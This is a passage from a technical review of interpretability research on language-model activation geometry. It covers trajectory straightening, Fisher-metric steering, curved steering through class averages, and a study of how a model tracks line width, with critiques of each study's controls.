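In a third experiment, King and colleagues trained some small GPT-2 models with a penalty on large angles in layers 7 and 8, and others with a reward for them. The straighter models had slightly lower entropy on all three test datasets, and the more bent ones had higher entropy on two. But the comparison included only sentences whose angles had changed in the intended direction in both kinds of model, so the effect on ordinary text could differ.

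The models' average prediction error on held-out text was similar in all conditions. If straighter paths made the next word easier to predict, the penalty should have reduced this error and the reward should have increased it. At least in these small models, straightening made predictions more confident without making them more accurate.

### How context changes the path

Straightening also depends on the input text. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the angle fell from the first layer to later layers of Gemma-2-27B. On 600 story passages, the drop was greatest in layers 15 to 25. Shuffling the tokens within each passage made the drop much smaller, so it depends on token order and not just on which tokens appear.

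They also assigned a common word to each square of a 6 × 6 grid and gave the model long random walks between neighbouring squares. With more context, the model gave higher scores to words on neighbouring squares, and the paths of short test walks became straighter. Across five context lengths, the average straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores of neighbouring words, although this is based on only five averages. In a more complex grid, paths also straightened over steps that the model had never seen but could infer from the layout.

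A flat map could produce this result without any tendency to go straight. If the model learns to place the words' activations in a flat grid, a random walk that stays clear of the edges goes straight a quarter of the time, turns 90 degrees half the time and doubles back a quarter of the time. The average angle would then be 90 degrees, below the 120 for unrelated words, because neighbouring words had moved closer together.

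When the prompt consisted of worked examples, straightening did not track learning. In one task, the prompt gave eight countries with their capitals, and the model had to name the capital of a ninth. As examples accumulated, the path became straighter over the fixed formatting between question and answer, but not over the answer itself. On riddles, eight examples made the path through the answer more bent. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different tasks. They did not change any activations, so they do not claim that straightening causes better predictions.

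They repeated the first grid experiment with Menger curvature and again found straighter paths with more context. However, they first rescaled every step to length 1, which makes Menger curvature exactly 2 sin(θ/2). The curvature then depends only on the angle θ, so this is not an independent check.

Averages over a text can also hide differences within sentences. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) ran Qwen3-4B on stories and found that the angle rose just before the end of a sentence, reached its minimum at the last word, then recovered. The pattern remained after they controlled for word position, story and three measures of processing difficulty. Researchers comparing texts should therefore check that the texts contain similar numbers of sentence endings.

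### Paths through layers and the spacetime analogy

Other studies follow one token through successive layers instead of successive tokens at one layer. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, by Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), interprets the turns in this path by analogy with general relativity, in which mass curves spacetime and so bends the paths of light and matter. In the analogy, context bends the token's path.

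The comparison used random paths with the same step lengths as the real ones but random directions, so the baseline angle is 90 degrees, not 120. Angles below 80 or above 100 degrees counted as signs of curvature. In the base version of BERT, 45 of 1,100 angles met this criterion, compared with none in the random paths. In the large version, 633 of 2,300 did.

This comparison rules out the possibility that successive layers move the activation in unrelated random directions, but it does not test whether the space is curved. A perfectly straight path has only angles below 80 degrees, so by this test it would count as strong evidence of curvature.

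Their second measure, the path's length divided by the straight-line distance between its ends, avoids that problem. For N perpendicular steps of equal length, this ratio is √N, or 3.46 for BERT's 12 layers. Random paths came close to this, at 3.42, but the real paths averaged 5.29. A ratio above √N means that later steps partly cancel earlier ones, which can happen in flat space if one layer adds information and another removes it.

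The analogy also plays no part in the measurements, because Di Sipio and colleagues computed the angles and lengths with ordinary Euclidean geometry. The metric they propose is based on the products that determine how much one token attends to another in a transformer. It assigns a number to each pair of tokens rather than a length to each small step. That number can be negative and can change when the two tokens swap roles, and the researchers acknowledge that the metric is not truly Riemannian.

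Other researchers have used similar measures without the analogy. He and colleagues found that paths through the layers also straighten at the last word of a sentence. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) reports that, in three small models, angles averaged 41 to 48 degrees for reasoning prompts and 15 to 18 degrees for changes of wording. With random embeddings, prompt types differed by less than 3 degrees.

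Di Sipio and colleagues modelled their final test on the 1919 eclipse observations, which showed the Sun bending starlight. They used 50 sets of sentences such as "They went to the river bank yesterday". Removing "river" changed the path of "bank" through BERT's layers more than removing "yesterday" did. Context therefore affects a word's activations, as one would expect from attention whether the space is flat or curved. Removing "river", unlike removing "yesterday", also moves "bank" one position earlier. BERT adds a separate vector for each position, so part of the difference may come from this shift. Replacing "river" with another single-token word would keep "bank" in the same position, but to test the analogy itself, one would have to check whether the proposed metric predicts the path better than a flat-space model does.

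## Distances defined by the model's outputs, and tests by intervention

We can measure a step in activation space by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. Straight-line length gives every direction equal weight, but the model's later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. They may amplify a small step in one direction and discard a large step in another.

### The Fisher metric and its pullback

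Suppose a model's next-token probabilities pᵢ change by small amounts dpᵢ. The Fisher metric gives this change the squared length Σ dpᵢ²/pᵢ, so a change of 0.01 counts for more when it affects an unlikely token. Half the squared length is approximately the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

A language model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, one per token, with pᵢ proportional to e raised to the power of the logit zᵢ. In terms of the logits, the squared length is dzᵀF dz, where F is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ. If J holds the partial derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation, a small step dh in activation space has squared length dhᵀG dh, where

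G = JᵀFJ.

This is constructed like a decoder's pullback metric, except that the later layers replace the decoder and F replaces the equal weights on the outputs.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, and the model chooses between two tokens. The logits are 3x and 0, so y has no effect. If p is the probability of the first token, G is diagonal with entries 9p(1 − p) and 0. At p = 0.5, a step of 0.1 along x has length 0.15, while a step of any size along y has length 0. At p = 0.99, a step of 0.1 along x has length 0.03. The metric therefore depends on the activation, and in a real model it also depends on the rest of the prompt.

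Since some nonzero steps have length zero, G isn't a proper metric unless we add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it. G also measures only effects on the next-token prediction, so a direction that stores information for a later token has length zero if it doesn't affect that prediction.

Hellinger distance is a related measure that also works for distributions far apart:

d_H(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2,

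where √p is the list of square roots of the probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. For small steps it equals the Fisher length divided by √8, so the two give the same shortest paths.

Hellinger distance levels off quickly. If a model gives 0.9 to the correct weekday and 0.05 to each neighbouring day, its answer for Monday is 0.76 away from its answer for Tuesday, 0.97 from Wednesday's and 1 from Thursday's. To recover the order of the days, we have to add up short steps along a path.

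### How unequal the directions are

In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed G exactly for 100 contexts at each of four layers of GPT-2 Small, where D is 768. They report that G deviates from the Euclidean metric by more than 97% at every layer.

Wang and colleagues compared G with the closest multiple of the identity matrix, so the deviation reflects how unequally G weights different directions and doesn't depend on its overall scale. For example, if G were 0.03 times the identity, it would weight all directions equally and their measure would give 0%, whereas subtracting the identity itself would leave a difference of 97%. Their measure equals √(1 − R/D), where R is the participation ratio of G's eigenvalues.

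The percentage makes the inequality look more extreme than it is. A metric that weighted half the directions equally and ignored the rest would deviate by 71%, and one that used only a tenth of them would deviate by 95%.

The effective rank, which is e raised to the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares, is easier to interpret. Its median rose from 18 at layer 3 to 131 at layer 11, or from 2.4% to 17.1% of D. It comes from the same eigenvalues as the deviation, so the two figures count as one finding. Wang and colleagues report effective ranks of 3 to 6 out of 4,096 for two models with 8 billion parameters. However, their approximation kept 50 directions, so these values could not have exceeded 50 and aren't comparable with those for GPT-2.

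The effective rank describes how many directions affect the next token at one activation, so it differs from the intrinsic dimension, which describes how a set of activations spreads out. A large deviation from the Euclidean metric isn't evidence of curvature. If G were the same everywhere and had no zero eigenvalues, rescaling the coordinates would make it Euclidean, and its geodesics would be straight lines.

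### Choosing a steering direction with G

Wang and colleagues also used G for steering. Let q be the gradient of a concept's score, so that a small step δ changes the score by q·δ. Among all steps that change the score by a given amount, the one with the smallest effect on the output is proportional to G⁻¹q. The shortest such step in Euclidean distance is proportional to q.

Suppose G is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and q is (1, 1). To raise the score by 1, the Euclidean method takes the step (0.5, 0.5), which has squared length 1.25 under G. The step (0.2, 0.8) raises the score by the same amount but has squared length 0.8.

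The experiments covered three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". Wang and colleagues compared interventions that changed the target form's probability by the same amount, and measured their side effects as the KL divergence among unrelated tokens. Replacing G with the identity, while keeping the rest of the procedure, made the median side effect 1.30 times as large in GPT-2. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was 1.79 and 2.45 times as large. The difference was not significant at the deepest layer they tested in each of the two larger models.

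The comparison is well controlled because only the metric changes. However, G is built to minimise small changes in the output, and the test also measures changes in the output. The result mainly shows that the small-step approximation remains useful for steps of practical size. It is not evidence that activations lie on a curved manifold, because the method does not use the shape of the activation cloud.

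### Steering along curves through class averages

Wurgaft and colleagues used the shape of the cloud of activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B addition questions about weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. For each question, they recorded the final-token activation at layer 28 and the output probabilities, then fitted two curves per task.

1. Project the activations onto their first 64 principal components, and average those with the same correct answer. This gives seven points for weekdays and 91 for ages.
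2. Fit a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the averages. It forms a closed loop for weekdays and months, and an open curve for letters and ages.
3. Average the output probabilities for each answer, take square roots, and fit a second curve through the results. For weekdays, each distribution has eight entries, one for each day and one for all other tokens.

To steer from one answer to another, the researchers replaced the activation with each of 50 points along the activation curve in turn, and averaged the resulting probabilities over 16 prompts. As a baseline, they steered along the straight line between the two class averages. Probability moved through the intermediate answers in order along the curve, but often jumped between answers that weren't neighbours along the straight line. Near the line's midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any answer.

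They scored how natural each output p was by its Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), from the nearest point q on the output curve, and summed these distances along the path. A low total means that steering produced outputs close to those the model gives without intervention.

They then ran the test in reverse. They started with the straight line between two averages in activation space and adjusted this path until the model's outputs along it followed the output curve. They used an R² score, which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how closely the adjusted path matched the activation curve.

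| Measure | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 49 | 84 | 48 | 909 |
| Total distance from output curve, curved steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Total distance from output curve, straight steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Correlation with distance along output curve, activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with distance along output curve, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
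| R² in reverse test, adjusted path | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| R² in reverse test, straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve did better than steering along the straight line in every task, by a factor of 2.8 on average, but the two methods differed in more than the shape of the path. Curved steering replaced only the first 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's own activation. Straight steering replaced all 4,096 coordinates with values interpolated between two averages, which removed everything specific to the prompt. Some of the difference in scores could come from how much of the activation each method replaced.

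The correlations are high partly because both curves pass through the answers in the same order, so distance along either one grows with the number of answers between two points. If the gaps between successive ages varied independently on the two curves, with a standard deviation of half their average, the correlation over 91 ages would still be about 0.98. The straight-line figures compare a straight distance in activation space with a distance along a curve in output space. Comparing straight activation distances with straight Hellinger distances would be fairer.

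The reverse test is more informative because the procedure received only the output curve and had to find the activations. But many points on that curve are close to the average output for some answer, and the activations that produce such an output are likely to be near that answer's average activation. The R² score also doesn't measure departures from the activation curve in directions where the curve barely extends. The match at layer 28 may not hold at earlier layers, since Gupta and colleagues found a staircase response at layer 2.

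### Grids and a video model

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to two dimensions by assigning common words to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid and a 9 × 9 cylinder. Each prompt was a random walk of 2,048 words between neighbouring nodes. They fitted a smooth surface through the average activation for each node, using the node's known position as its coordinates. Distances along the activation surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output surface for both shapes. With straight-line distances, the correlation was 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder.

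On the grid, moving along one coordinate of the surface shifted the predicted words along that coordinate and barely along the other. This result is harder to attribute to order alone, because the surface must separate two variables, but the researchers supplied both variables when they fitted the surface.

In the model that predicts images of a car in a valley, distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.996 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The 0.996 is weak evidence because Wurgaft and colleagues computed the "outputs" from the activations instead of using the model's predictions. They calculated the probability of each car position from the distance between the activation and the average activation for that position, so a close match is unsurprising. The predicted images are better evidence, because the car in them moved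 smoothly when steering followed the activation curve but not when it followed a straight line.

### A learned path without class labels

Fitting these curves requires the correct answer for every prompt and a decision about whether the curve closes. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, tried to avoid both requirements. They trained an encoder so that the straight-line distance between two codes matched the Hellinger distance between the model's corresponding outputs. They used the encoder's pullback metric because it takes less compute than one that passes through the model's later layers. To steer, they started with 50 steps along a straight line and adjusted the points to shorten the path under this metric.

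The method still needs a list of the possible answers, and the evaluation used class averages as endpoints. The table gives the average distance from the output curve on the same four tasks for an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. These scores are on a different scale from those in the previous table.

| Path | Coordinates replaced | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
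| Straight line | 64 components | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Curve through labelled averages | 64 components | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Learned path | All 4,096 | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |

The first two rows provide the comparison missing from the earlier study, because both paths replace the same 64 components. The curve brought almost no gain. Its outputs were about 11% closer to natural outputs for letters, equally close for weekdays, and slightly farther for months and ages.

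This doesn't refute the earlier result, because both paths mostly failed to steer the model. For weekdays, a day of the week was the most likely next token at only 4 to 5% of the points along either path. Two paths that barely change the output will get similar scores whatever their shapes. Letters are a better test, since a letter was the most likely token at about 80% of points. The curve had a small advantage in the letter test.

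The learned path was much better on weekdays and months but worst on letters and ages. It also ended with a higher probability of the target answer in every task, for example 0.20 instead of 0.05 for weekdays. All the paths end at the target's average activation, so their shape can't explain this second advantage. But the learned path's intervention replaces the whole activation, while the others change only the 64 components.

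Oozeer and colleagues leave one control to future work, a straight line through all 4,096 coordinates. Their other results make this control especially important. When they trained encoders on the 64 components, every variant they tested on weekdays and months scored almost the same as the straight line. For weekdays, they also computed paths using the exact pullback metric through the later layers, and these differed from the learned paths by an average of only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints.

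Oozeer and colleagues conclude that the encoder is a faithful substitute for the exact metric. But both sets of paths started as straight lines, and they would also agree this closely if neither had moved far. Reporting each path's distance from its starting line would distinguish the two explanations.

### Steering a model's estimate of an average

Weekdays are a poor test of a continuous curve because no known texts produce activations in the gaps between days. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) instead studied a concept that can take intermediate values. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution.

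When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the average activations lay along a smooth curve. Sarfati and colleagues then steered activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. When they steered along a straight line, the output distribution became much wider by the time its mean reached 500, whereas its width stayed close to 100 when they followed a spline through the averages. They show this in plots but report no score for either method.

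The widening must come from the model's final rescaling step or from outputs that are not exactly normal, because a straight path alone would not produce it. The test took place at the last layer, where moving along a straight line averages the model's logits, apart from the effect of the rescaling. If the outputs at 300 and 700 were exact normal distributions with a standard deviation of 100, averaging their logits would give a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation.

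A curved set of activations can still allow a linear readout. Linear classifiers were 87% accurate at the first layer and 99% accurate at the last in identifying which of nine means had produced an activation. However, classifiers trained to separate two neighbouring means worked less well for means farther away, so no single direction captured the whole range.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the mean and standard deviation add linearly. Starting from the average activation for a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, they added one shift for a new mean and another for a new standard deviation. The result did not match the actual average activation for the new pair of values. This is more direct evidence against linearity than a curve alone, because Olah considers addition central to the linear hypothesis. But the test covers only these two variables, and the model might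 represent the distribution using other variables that do add.

### From better steering to correct geometry

If steering along a curve works better than steering along a straight line, the reason may simply be that the curve passes through the class averages in order. When a path from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, the model is likely to produce those answers in turn, whether or not the activations between the averages are meaningful. Better steering therefore does not by itself show that the curve is the model's own geometry.

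Most of these studies take that order from the labels. Wurgaft and colleagues used the known order of letters and ages, and Sarfati and colleagues used the known means. For weekdays and months, Wurgaft and colleagues instead ordered the averages by their angle in the first two principal components, so the circular order is a property of the activations.

A useful control would connect the same averages with straight segments. If this path steered as well as the spline, the smooth curve would add nothing. A second control would connect the averages in the wrong order, because a low (good) naturalness score is not evidence that the order is correct. The score uses the nearest point anywhere on the output curve, so an output typical of Friday scores well even if it appears between Monday and Tuesday.

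The score also depends only on outputs. In the example with coordinates x and y, moving an activation any distance along y leaves its output unchanged, so the output can score as natural even if no text would produce that activation. An ordinary text can also produce an output that is far from the curve. If a sentence left it unclear whether the day was Monday or Thursday, a model could reasonably split its probability between the two, but that output would score as unnatural.

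The strength of the straight baseline also differs between studies. Wang and colleagues changed only the metric, so the cause of their gain is the clearest. Wurgaft and colleagues changed both the path and the number of coordinates they replaced. Oozeer and colleagues matched the number of coordinates for two paths but not for the learned one. The Curveball results for tones of writing show that a curved path doesn't always bring a gain, even when both methods have a strong effect.

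The tasks are also simpler than most uses of steering. Each concept has one or two dimensions and a known list of values, and the model gives the value directly as its next token. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested abstract concepts such as refusal or flattery. Fitting a surface through averages becomes impractical as the dimension grows, for the same reason that dense sampling does.

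### A curve with a known use

Evidence about how later layers use a curve can support stronger conclusions than steering alone can. In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters are already on the current line and determine whether the next word will fit.

"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" reports that as the number of characters in the current line grows, a language model's activations move along a curve in a low-dimensional part of activation space. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, twist this curve to estimate how much room is left before the line's limit. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

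A simplified example shows why a curve is useful here. Suppose the model encodes a count n as the point on a circle at angle a·n, where a is a small constant, and encodes the line width w as the point at angle a·w. If an attention head rotates the count's point by 5a, its inner product with the width's point is cos(a(w − n − 5)), which is largest when five characters remain. If the model instead encoded n and w as positions along a straight line, their inner product would be proportional to nw, which keeps growing with n and has no peak near the end of the line.

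Gurnee and colleagues checked their account by changing activations and observing the effect on line breaks. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions. Their account therefore explains the model's errors as well as its successful predictions. By contrast, a path through activation space could steer the model well even if the model never used the path's shape.
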